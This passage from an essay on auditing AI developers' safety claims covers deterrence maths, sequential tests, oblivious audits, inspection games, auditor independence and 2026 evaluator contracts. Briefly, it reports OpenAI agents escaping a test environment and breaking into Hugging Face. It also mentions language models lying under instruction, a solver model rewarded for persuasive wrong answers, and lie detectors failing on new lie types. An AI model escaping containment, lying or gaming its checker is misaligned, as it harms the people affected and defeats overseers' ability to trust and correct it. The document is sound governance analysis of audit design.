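The lowest audit rate that deters lying is now 20 / (0.75 × 100), or about 27%, up from 25%. Missed lies reduce the expected penalty for lying, and false accusations reduce the reward for honesty. A percentage point of either error weakens deterrence by the same amount. In their economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) credit this result to the economist Png.

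The corrected condition applies when an honest developer would also file a report that the auditor might check. If an honest developer would instead report "unsafe" and shelve the model, and the auditor does not check such reports, the honest developer runs no risk of a false alarm and 25% is still enough. Only developers with safe models then face false alarms, and they lose about $1.3m per report on average even though they have done nothing wrong. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities. An AI developer might respond to the risk of false alarms by publishing fewer results or by refusing audits that the law does not require.

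Lando and Mungan (2018) reject the conventional view that both errors harm deterrence equally. They argue that false convictions can also deter too much, discourage harmless acts or even increase deterrence in a useful way. The effect depends largely on the kind of mistake. Everyone in a neighbourhood, burglars included, risks being wrongly arrested for someone else's burglary, so that risk gives nobody a reason to burgle. But when an auditor checks a named developer's report and wrongly accuses the developer, the auditor has usually found a violation that never happened. Only honest reports are exposed to that mistake, so the conventional formula fits audits fairly well.

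*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested the theory on students in Milan. Each student had €10 and could take €10 from another student, at the risk of a €10 fine. When every thief was fined and nobody else was, 29% stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief was fined but so were half of the honest students, 87% stole. In a second experiment, which gave each student only one decision, 75% stole when half of the thieves escaped the fine, and 92% stole when half of the honest students were fined.

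Both errors changed the average payoff from stealing by €5, so the formula predicts no difference between their effects. Rizzolli and Stanca attributed the difference to risk aversion, since it disappeared when they adjusted the students' starting money to make the temptation equal. The experiment's 50% error rates are far higher than any auditor would accept, and the stakes were small. But for a company that a single penalty could bankrupt, false alarms may do more damage than the formula implies.

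### How errors add up

If each audit has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest developer that goes through 12 audits has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false accusation. At an audit rate of 27%, 12 audits correspond to about 45 "safe" reports. An auditor that separately checks a dozen claims in one system card creates the same risk in a single launch.

Repetition also gives the auditor more chances to catch a persistent liar. The auditor has a 21% chance of catching each false report, so a developer that files 12 has a 94% chance of being caught at least once. Both calculations assume that errors are independent from one audit to the next, but an auditor that missed a lie because it had no access to the test logs will probably miss the same kind of lie next year.

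If audits deter every developer from lying, any accusation the auditor makes is false. Suppose 90 developers truthfully report "safe", and the auditor checks 24 of them and wrongly accuses one or two. If another ten developers lie, the auditor exposes about two of them, and roughly 36% of its accusations are false. This share, called the false discovery rate, depends on how many developers lie as well as on the quality of the audit.

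AI auditors can report false findings at a very high rate. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues asked AI agents to find patterns in other models' behaviour, such as an image model drawing too many right-handed people. When the agents relied on their own judgement and ran no statistical tests, between about 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. A statistical filter reduced the rate to around the 10% target, but the agents then made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues also designed a procedure that recovers some of the lost discoveries. The study tested patterns in models rather than developers' reports, but an auditor that hands its work to AI agents would face the same trade-off.

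An auditor can reduce false accusations by accusing a developer only when a second, independent audit confirms the first. This lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% (0.05²), but it also lowers the detection rate from 80% to 64% (0.8²). The table compares this design with others.

| Audit design | d | f | Lowest sufficient audit rate | False accusations per 1,000 honest "safe" reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
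| No false alarms | 80% | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| Running example with false alarms | 80% | 5% | 27% | 13 |
| Twice as many false alarms | 80% | 10% | 29% | 29 |
| Half the detection rate | 40% | 5% | 57% | 29 |
| Second audit must confirm the first | 64% | 0.25% | 31% | 1 |

Confirmation adds little cost because the auditor repeats only the few audits that raise an alarm. When developers are honest, auditing with confirmation costs about 24% more in total than the running example, and the chance of at least one false accusation in 12 audits falls from 46% to 3%.

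### More audits or deeper audits

An auditor with more money can check more reports or check each one more thoroughly. Without false alarms, doubling the detection rate halves the required audit rate. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, doubling the detection rate from 40% to 80% cuts the required audit rate by slightly more than half, from 57% to 27%. An audit that detects 80% of lies is therefore worth up to 2.1 times the price of one that detects 40%. It also means fewer audits of honest developers, and so fewer false accusations.

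The benefit of deeper audits then shrinks. A perfect detection rate would lower the required audit rate only from 27% to 21%, so an auditor that now pays $2m per audit should pay at most about $2.5m for one that catches every false report.

What raises d depends on what the auditor is checking. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources. Access ranged from the model's outputs alone to its internal calculations. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the size of the auditing network. They tried three tasks:

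- **Fairness.** The auditor estimated how differently a small classifier treats two groups. More queries and larger auditing networks reduced the error considerably, and access to the model's internals helped little. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already hold the information.
- **Faithful answers.** The auditor judged whether a developer had passed on the model's real response to a query. With outputs alone it did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Each of three further kinds of access, to the raw score behind the output and to two of the hidden layers, improved the result.
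- **Lies by language models.** The auditor judged whether a model's reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the probability that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the auditor scored 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer it scored 0.92, and with both advantages 0.98.

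In the faithful-answers task, more frequent audits cannot make up for missing access. An auditor that is only guessing raises alarms about true reports as often as about false ones, so d − f is zero and no audit rate deters misreporting.

High scores may also fail to carry over. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on new types. If suspicion scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the auditor holds false alarms at 5%, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a detection rate of about 95%, and a score of 0.67 to one of about 15%. In the running example the required audit rate would go from 22% to almost 200%, which is impossible. An auditor that measured d on familiar cases could therefore set an audit rate that deters nobody. (The lies in these tests came from models that researchers had instructed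 to lie or put under pressure, so the figures only illustrate how far detection can fall.)

Real auditors often cannot choose how deeply they investigate. Goyal and colleagues describe METR's investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

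### Letting evidence accumulate

The 46% figure comes from treating each audit as a separate test with its own 5% risk. An auditor can instead keep one running test across all of them.

Ordinary statistical tests do not allow this. They require the auditor to fix the number of observations in advance, and they produce a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as the auditor's if the report is true. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who looks at the p-value after every observation and stops as soon as it seems significant is certain to eventually reject a true claim.

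A sequential test lets the auditor check the results at any time. Suppose a developer reports that its model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and the auditor suspects that the true figure is 30%. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and sends the model harmful requests one at a time, multiplying the score by 0.3/0.1, or 3, each time the model complies and by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, each time it refuses. The auditor flags the report if the score ever reaches 20.

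If the report is true, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1, so the score does not grow on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. If the gambler had a 10% chance of ever reaching $20, stopping there would yield at least $2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop or continue as it likes, and the risk of a false accusation stays at or below 5%. For a maximum risk of α, the threshold is 1/α. If the true figure is 30%, the score grows by about 17% per request in the long run and reaches 20 after a little more than 20 requests on average.

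The idea is old. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that such a test is equivalent to the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test without its lower limit for accepting the claim. The newer theory covers any non-negative multiplier whose average is at most 1 when the claim is true, so an auditor can combine different kinds of tests in one score.

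An auditor that carries the score from one release to the next limits an honest developer's total risk of a false accusation to 5%, whether there are 12 audits or 100. But this slows detection when a developer begins to misreport after years of honest reports, because those reports have pushed the score well below 1. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the initial bet among many scores that start at different times, then adding the scores up. A score that starts near the change isn't lowered by the earlier years of honest reports.

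### Checking a bill for tokens

Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, applied a sequential test to a simple kind of misreporting, in which a provider misstates how many tokens a model used. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models produce, and companies that provide access to models usually charge per token. The same text can correspond to different numbers of tokens, so a customer who sees only the text and the bill cannot tell how many the model used.

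The auditor sends a series of prompts and records each answer together with the tokens the provider reports. It also needs the probability the model assigns to each possible next token at each point. It uses these probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. The evidence from answer i, written Eᵢ, is the reported number of tokens minus this estimate.

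The auditor's score M starts at 1 and changes with every answer:

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ).

The number λ determines how much the score changes when a provider reports more or fewer tokens than expected. In the experiments it was 0.07 for a small Llama model. If a provider reports three tokens more than expected, the auditor multiplies the score by 1 + 0.07 × 3, or 1.21. If the provider reports three fewer, the auditor multiplies it by 0.79. The auditor flags the provider once the score exceeds 20.

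A faithful provider's answers sometimes use more tokens than the estimate and sometimes fewer, but the differences average zero. The score is then a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and the gambler's argument limits the chance of a false flag to 5%, provided λ is small enough that the score can never become negative. If a provider overstates every bill, the differences average more than zero and the score tends to grow exponentially. With λ at 0.07 and no random variation, a constant overstatement of three tokens would push the score past 20 on the 16th answer, and an overstatement of one token would do so on the 45th.

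Random variation slows detection in practice. Velasco and colleagues simulated providers of three small models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, and the test caught the unfaithful ones after fewer than about 70 answers. They also ran 150 audits of a faithful provider for each model, with up to 100 answers per audit. The test flagged none of them, so its 5% limit on false accusations is cautious. Smaller overstatements take longer to catch, but they also overcharge customers less.

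The auditor can run the test on old bills that customers have saved, so a provider that stops misreporting when an audit begins may still be caught. The main obstacle is that providers of closed models would have to give the auditor access to the probabilities. According to *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing closed services, checking is straightforward when a model is public, but existing methods for closed services each solve only part of the problem. The paper also finds that checks on hidden reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but never see, can still miss some misreporting.

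### Why safety claims are harder to check

A token count has an exact meaning, and the auditor can compare it with a number the model supplies. Each answer gives the auditor another observation with little effort. But checking a safety claim usually requires someone to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and in biology or cybersecurity that may take an expert.

Safety claims also tend to assert that something is absent. One clear failure can disprove the claim that a model has no serious weaknesses, but a series of passes cannot prove it. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations. An auditor that samples 70 conversations at random has a 7% chance of seeing this even once, and would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

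Zhou and colleagues deal with this asymmetry by running two tests at once. One tests the claim that the model performs well enough on every sizeable group of inputs. The other tests the auditor's claim that its search will find a group where the model does badly. Rejecting the auditor's claim means that the model has passed this audit. It shows that the model is sound in general only if the auditor would eventually find a weakness if one exists and has a large enough budget. They also prove that an auditor can't reliably declare a pass before using up the budget it set for its search.

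An auditor can find failures quickly if it looks in the right place. In simulations with science questions, an auditor that already knew the weak area needed only about 15 to 25 observations, while auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a weakness. In a test on real clinical notes, an AI system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories without knowing in advance which they were.

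Even a proven failure does not show that the developer knew its report was wrong, so a low f in the statistical test does not guarantee a low f for accusations of dishonesty.

### Hiding the audited queries from the provider

All these tests assume that the auditor sees the same behaviour as everyone else. A provider that knows which queries come from the auditor could treat them differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, designed a procedure that conceals which answers the auditor uses:

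1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of queries.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it can't change them later without detection.
3. The auditor retrieves a random selection of the answers. A technique called private information retrieval keeps the provider from learning which ones.

The procedure works like selecting reports at random after all of them have arrived. The provider cannot tell which answers will be audited, so to be confident of passing, it must meet the standard across the whole set. A dishonest provider would therefore have to alter more answers, which makes it easier for the auditor to catch with check queries, whose correct answers the auditor already knows from another source.

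Godinot and colleagues applied the method to fairness audits of classifiers on three datasets, and calculated that it often roughly doubles the probability of detection. With 50 check queries, detection rose from 68% to 90% in the most favourable case, an audit for racial disparities in predictions of reoffending. With these detection rates, the required audit rate in the running example would fall from 29% to 22%, ignoring false alarms. In the least favourable case, a hate-speech dataset with one very small group, detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. At 2.8%, a developer in the running example who was certain to be audited would expect to lose $2.8m for a $20m gain.

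These figures hold only if the agreed set represents how people really use the model, because the procedure doesn't test behaviour outside it. The provider must also cooperate, the check queries must look like all the others, and their known answers must be correct. If the auditor collected those answers from the provider's public service and the model has changed since, the auditor could falsely accuse an honest provider.

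The calculations also assume that the provider wants to be fairly sure of passing. The theorem gives a number of altered answers that is enough for this, but it does not prove that fewer would fail. The doubling comes largely from this caution, because the simulated provider removes the whole disparity when it needs to remove only half. A provider willing to take more risk would be harder to catch than the figures suggest, so the procedure does not guarantee a doubling of d.

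## Whether the auditor will audit and publish what it finds

The audit rates worked out so far assume commitment, meaning the auditor keeps checking reports even when it expects all of them to be true. Economists model the case without commitment as an *inspection game*, where the auditor checks a report only if the audit seems worth its cost. In the running example, an audit still costs $2m (c), but the auditor now gains $25m (v) each time it exposes a false report. This gain might be a government reward, new donations, or the value the auditor places on protecting the public.

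When a "safe" report arrives, let q be the probability that it is false. An audit exposes a false report with probability d, so checking is worth q × d × v on average. The auditor is indifferent when this equals the cost:

q* = c / (d × v) = 2 / (0.8 × 25) = 0.10.

If more than 10% of "safe" reports were false, the auditor would check every one. Developers would then lose $60m on average by lying, so they would stop. If fewer than 10% were false, the auditor would check none, and every lie would earn $20m. In equilibrium, exactly 10% of "safe" reports are false, which leaves the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking. Developers must also be indifferent between lying and honesty, or they would all lie or all be honest. This requires an audit rate of g / (d × F), or 25%. An auditor that can commit to a rate just above 25% stops all lying, but without commitment it checks 25%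 of reports and some developers still lie.

Suppose 90 of 120 developers have safe models and 30 have unsafe ones. In equilibrium, 10 of the 30 lie, so the auditor receives 100 "safe" reports. It checks 25 of them and exposes two lies on average. It spends $50m and gains $50m, so it is no better off than if it had checked none. This pattern can arise without anyone choosing at random. If gains vary slightly among developers, those with more to gain will lie and the rest will be honest.

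### Why a higher penalty reduces auditing

Suppose a government doubles the penalty to $200m. Lying is no longer worth the risk, so fewer developers do it. The auditor then finds too few lies to justify its costs, so it audits less often, until the audit rate falls to 12.5% and lying is worth the risk again. The share of false reports returns to 10%, because it depends only on the auditor's costs, rewards and detection rate.

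| Change to the running example | Audit rate | Share of "safe" reports that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 10% |
| Penalty doubles to $200m | 12.5% | 10% |
| Gain from lying doubles to $40m | 50% | 10% |
| Audit cost halves to $1m | 25% | 5% |
| Value of a catch doubles to $50m | 25% | 5% |
| Detection rate halves to 0.4 | 50% | 20% |

A higher penalty does reduce lying if the old penalty was below $25m, which is too low for any audit rate to deter a lie. It also reduces lying if the auditor receives part of the penalty. An auditor that keeps a quarter of each penalty gains $50m from catching a lie when the penalty is $200m, so doubling the penalty halves both the audit rate and the share of false reports.

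The auditor may also never audit if unsafe models are rare. If only 6 of the 120 models were unsafe, at most 5% of "safe" reports could be false, so an audit would be worth $1m on average, half its price. The auditor would never audit and the six developers of unsafe models would all lie, however large the penalty.

### What commitment is worth and how to restore it

Suppose each undetected false report does $25m of harm to the public. Without commitment, eight false reports go undetected among the 120 developers, so the harm is $200m, and the audits cost another $50m. If the auditor committed to auditing slightly more than 25% of "safe" reports, every developer would be honest. The auditor would then receive 90 "safe" reports and spend about $45m on audits.

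Without commitment, doubling the penalty leaves the total at $250m, because it saves $25m in audits but lets one more lie go undetected. With commitment, doubling the penalty halves the cost of the audits to about $22.5m. Higher penalties are therefore most useful when the auditor is bound to carry out the audits.

A law or contract can keep the auditor checking by paying for a fixed number of audits in advance, so that the auditor saves nothing by skipping one. The auditor can also publish its audit rate and choose reports by public lottery, which lets outsiders count the audits but not judge their quality. A government could instead give the work to an organisation that cares more about catching lies. If a catch were worth $100m to that organisation, only 2.5% of "safe" reports would be false. An auditor that wants to keep a reputation for vigilance may also go on checking without these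 arrangements.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies commitment in audits of "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of a person's data from a trained model after that person asks for deletion. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do less than it should. The auditor chooses how many tests to run and fines the company if any test fails. Lin and colleagues proved that disclosing the level of inspection beforehand is more cost-effective than keeping it secret, even though secrecy seems to give the auditor an advantage, because disclosure works as a commitment. In their experiments, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% over an existing benchmark, and the company's by up to 75%. The first figure may be due more to a low baseline than to a large benefit, since an auditor without commitment can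 end up with almost nothing, as in the running example. The company must also be able to rely on the disclosure, because it would ignore an announcement that the auditor could secretly break.

Lin and colleagues also found that the auditor can sometimes inspect less when deletion requests increase, because the company then removes data less thoroughly, which makes its failure easier to detect. The running example holds d fixed, but more extreme misreporting may be easier to detect.

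*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, by Agarwal, Lin, Braverman and Hazan, applies the inspection game to two AI models in training. A "solver" answers questions and gains from persuasive wrong answers, and an "auditor" decides whether to check them. The equilibrium has the same structure, but includes a penalty for the auditor when it flags a correct answer. In the running example, suppose a wrongful accusation costs the auditor $20m and happens in 5% of audits of honest reports. Auditing an honest report then costs $1m more on average, and the auditor is willing to check only if at least about 14% of "safe" reports are false. Punishing auditors for false accusations in order to protect developers can therefore lead to more lying.

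They also showed that the equilibrium is generally unstable when both sides learn gradually, so the two models may not settle there. To address this, they used a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards in response to what the models do. In an experiment where one model wrote code and another checked it, this reduced false answers by 52% relative to the best alternative. A regulator could also raise the reward for catching misreporting after a quiet period. But the controller learned from many rounds of training, and a regulator sees only a few releases a year.

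### Paying auditors for catches or for vigilance

In the inspection game, a larger reward for catches lowers the share of false reports. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) argues, however, that government payments to auditors for each violation they find can fail completely.

In the model, 50 private auditors oversee 50 AI companies that are racing to bring a new capability to market. A company can move faster by skipping safety work, at some risk of disaster. Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tools, which cost 1 unit and let it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. Without them, it catches none. When an auditor catches an unsafe company, it makes the company slow down. Companies see the auditor's choice before deciding how safe to be.

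The government can't observe the quality of an auditor directly. It can offer a *bounty*, which it pays only when the auditor catches an unsafe company. Bova et al. (2024), the journal version, renamed this an "adversarial incentive". Or it can offer a "vigilant" incentive, which it pays every auditor but takes back from one that missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the formulas in the model give these profits:

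| What companies do | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant pay, good tools | Vigilant pay, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the auditor has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, good tools make companies behave safely, so an auditor that depends on bounties has nothing to catch. It earns more by not investing in the tools, and the companies then skip their safety work. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the auditor still never collects it. Vigilant pay is earned when companies behave safely, so it only has to exceed the 1 unit that the tools cost.

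Bova and colleagues then simulated auditors and companies that copy their more successful peers. They focused on cases where society would prefer safe development but companies left alone would not choose it. In the long run, no auditor invested in tools with bounties. With vigilant pay, many did, but not all. Once companies act safely out of habit, an auditor earns more without tools (first row of the table), so some auditors let their tools lapse and unsafe behaviour returns. Mixing bounties with vigilant pay weakened the effect of vigilant pay.

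These results seem to conflict with the inspection game, where a $25m reward keeps the auditor checking a quarter of the reports. They differ because developers in the inspection game don't know whether the auditor will check their reports, so some lie and the auditor has something to catch. In the model of Bova and colleagues, developers can see whether an auditor is any good, and they misbehave only when it is not. Bounties are therefore least useful for funding things that developers can observe, such as staff and tools.

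The case for vigilant pay depends on the strong assumptions that the government makes audits compulsory and later discovers at least some of the unsafe companies that auditors missed. The model also concerns unsafe development rather than false reports. Vigilant pay helps less when only about ten companies compete, which is closer to the situation in frontier AI.

Vigilant pay can also fail when nobody can see how hard the auditor works. If every developer is honest, a lazy auditor never misses a lie and never has to return its fee. In a *back-check*, a second team repeats a random selection of audits and compares the results, which can expose a lazy auditor even when the developer told the truth. If the team repeats 20% of audits and always recognises a skipped one, a loss of $10m is enough to deter an auditor from saving $2m by skipping the work.

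### When the auditor needs another invitation

A continuing relationship can make a developer more honest because it has future business to lose. But it can make the auditor less honest if the developer decides whether to invite the auditor back.

Suppose that access to a developer is worth $4m to the auditor at each release, in fees, data and professional standing. With a discount factor of 0.9, future access is worth $36m to the auditor today, and a higher discount factor would make it worth more. If publishing a damaging finding brings a 20% risk of losing access, the auditor expects to lose $7.2m by publishing. Catching a false report is then worth $17.8m instead of $25m, and the equilibrium share of "safe" reports that are false rises from 10% to 14%. If the risk is 50%, catching a false report is worth only $7m, and auditing is worthwhile only if that share is at least 36%. Among the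 120 developers it can't exceed 25%, even if everyone with an unsafe model lies, so the auditor stops checking.

Evaluators have acknowledged a pressure of this kind. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the evaluators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They later edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had cut nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They were worried about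 future investigations in general, so an evaluator may hold back even when it has no fee at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they audit comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

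Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years. They randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups of nearly equal size. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers made several changes together:

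- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had independent technical staff repeat a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

The researchers also took their own measurements at control plants and found that 59% exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The auditors there had reported only 7%. Many of the auditors' reported readings fell just below the legal limit, which would be unlikely if they had only measured badly.

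When someone other than the plant chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the pollution readings they reported were 50% to 70% higher. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked for plants in both groups, so it did not come merely from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, across the pollutants measured. The reductions came mainly from the plants that had polluted most, which also had the most to fear from the regulator. The researchers had made the regulator more likely to hear about a violation, without raising the legal penalties.

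Under the old arrangement, auditors reported only 7 in every 59 violations, or about 12%, if all the violations they reported were real. In the running example, with d at 0.12, a developer certain to be audited would expect to lose $12m for a $20m gain, so no audit rate would deter it. Reducing false reports of compliance by 80% would raise d to about 0.82, if the reduction applied equally to particulates. An audit rate of 24% would then be enough to deter the developer.

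Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have done little if auditors could still take the fee without measuring anything. The results are strong evidence that the whole package works where there are hundreds of plants and measurements can be repeated easily with instruments. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and a second team may need weeks to repeat a safety evaluation.

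### The evaluator contracts of autumn 2026

The largest AI developers still choose their own evaluators, and their contracts with those evaluators determine how much the public learns. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's earlier agreements. These required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, and they counted everything that unreleased models produced as "confidential information". OpenAI says it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, and it cites several critical-risk assessments that evaluators published under these terms.

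An evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish can find a false statement and be unable to expose it. In the inspection game, the value of finding a false statement therefore depends partly on the developer's consent, which weakens the evaluator's incentive to audit.

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. By October 8, its talks with some evaluators had progressed.

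On October 15, Anthropic announced three levels of access, which Reuters described:

- **Narrow investigations.** The evaluator examines a specific question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- **More information.** The evaluator can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluator can challenge them publicly.
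- **Access similar to an employee's.** The publication rights are much the same, but the evaluator sees far more. METR is at this level.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

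These terms preserve much of METR's incentive to find problems. Since then, METR has published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. Newer evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve their reports while they learn how its models work and the two sides establish a relationship. It has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. That is a sensible way to build trust, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending the company.

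OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors followed in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the parties' statements in the newsletter thezvi. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

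The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an *attestation*. Suppose an employee mentions that a team left a failed safety test out of a system card. Apollo would have to find the test records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. Readers could take that as a warning, but OpenAI might have been protecting a genuine trade secret, so they would learn much less from the refusal than from the original fact.

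METR can set its own priorities within the single training run it will examine, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring still needs an agreement on scope. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend to add about eight more in early 2027. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but ITPro notes that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to public auditing.

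### Trade secrets and independence

The companies have real secrets to protect, and Reuters reported that they fear losing them through evaluators who work inside one developer and may later work with a rival. They have discussed having employees observe evaluators and barring an evaluator's embedded staff from working at two developers at once. Evaluators' security is also a concern. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

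Confidentiality is a problem for auditing when the information a developer wants to keep secret is also evidence. For example, the way a company trained a model may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the model misbehaves. The developer can then cite a legitimate reason for removing an embarrassing fact, and readers can't tell which motive mattered. Anthropic's rule that METR may publicly dispute a redaction helps, because readers at least learn that there is a disagreement. It would help more if a third party could read the full text and judge the dispute.

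Critics object most to the developer's control over what evaluators see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. But an employee who wants to report a colleague's false statement may not want the company to know. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information in an outside collaboration, which could make others more cautious.

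These limits matter for misreporting after the fact, because an evaluator would look in such messages and conversations for proof that the developer knew. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on so much of it. In many cases the company approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it does not seek approval over the full text of reports. The 2026 terms are better than the blanket approval in OpenAI's earlier contracts, but an evaluator can still publish findings only about what the developer lets it examine.

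More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. Protection from retaliation would matter most to an auditor that expects to need access again.

Evaluators can also gain some independence by studying several developers together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the industry as a whole, and METR's agreements with the participating companies gave them no right to approve the report.

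### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. That policy removes the most obvious bribe, but assessors can still hope for another contract. In Gujarat, that hope was enough to produce false reports, even with no formal link between the fee and the result.

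METR relies on independent donors and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It raised about $71m in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose a client's fee. AVERI, the auditing organisation that Brundage leads, refuses cash from these companies and their executives but accepts model credits from six developers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Credits are less tempting than cash, but an auditor that runs many tests may find them hard to replace.

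Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would risk losing far more than a normal fee by publishing a damaging report.

Brundage has raised the possibility of pooled industry funding. If every developer paid into a common fund, no single company could punish an auditor by withholding its fee, much as in Gujarat. But a developer could still withhold access, which METR can't secure with its $71m. Copying the rest of the Gujarat scheme would also require someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, guarantee its access and send a second team to repeat some of its work.

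## How past findings can set the present audit rate

When an auditor evaluates the same developer repeatedly, it can use past findings to decide how closely to check the next report. In the simplest theoretical models, the auditor already knows what the developer gains by lying and how much the developer cares about the future, so it learns nothing new about the developer's character from the record. The record matters only because the auditor can reward a good one and punish a bad one.

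### What exposure costs later

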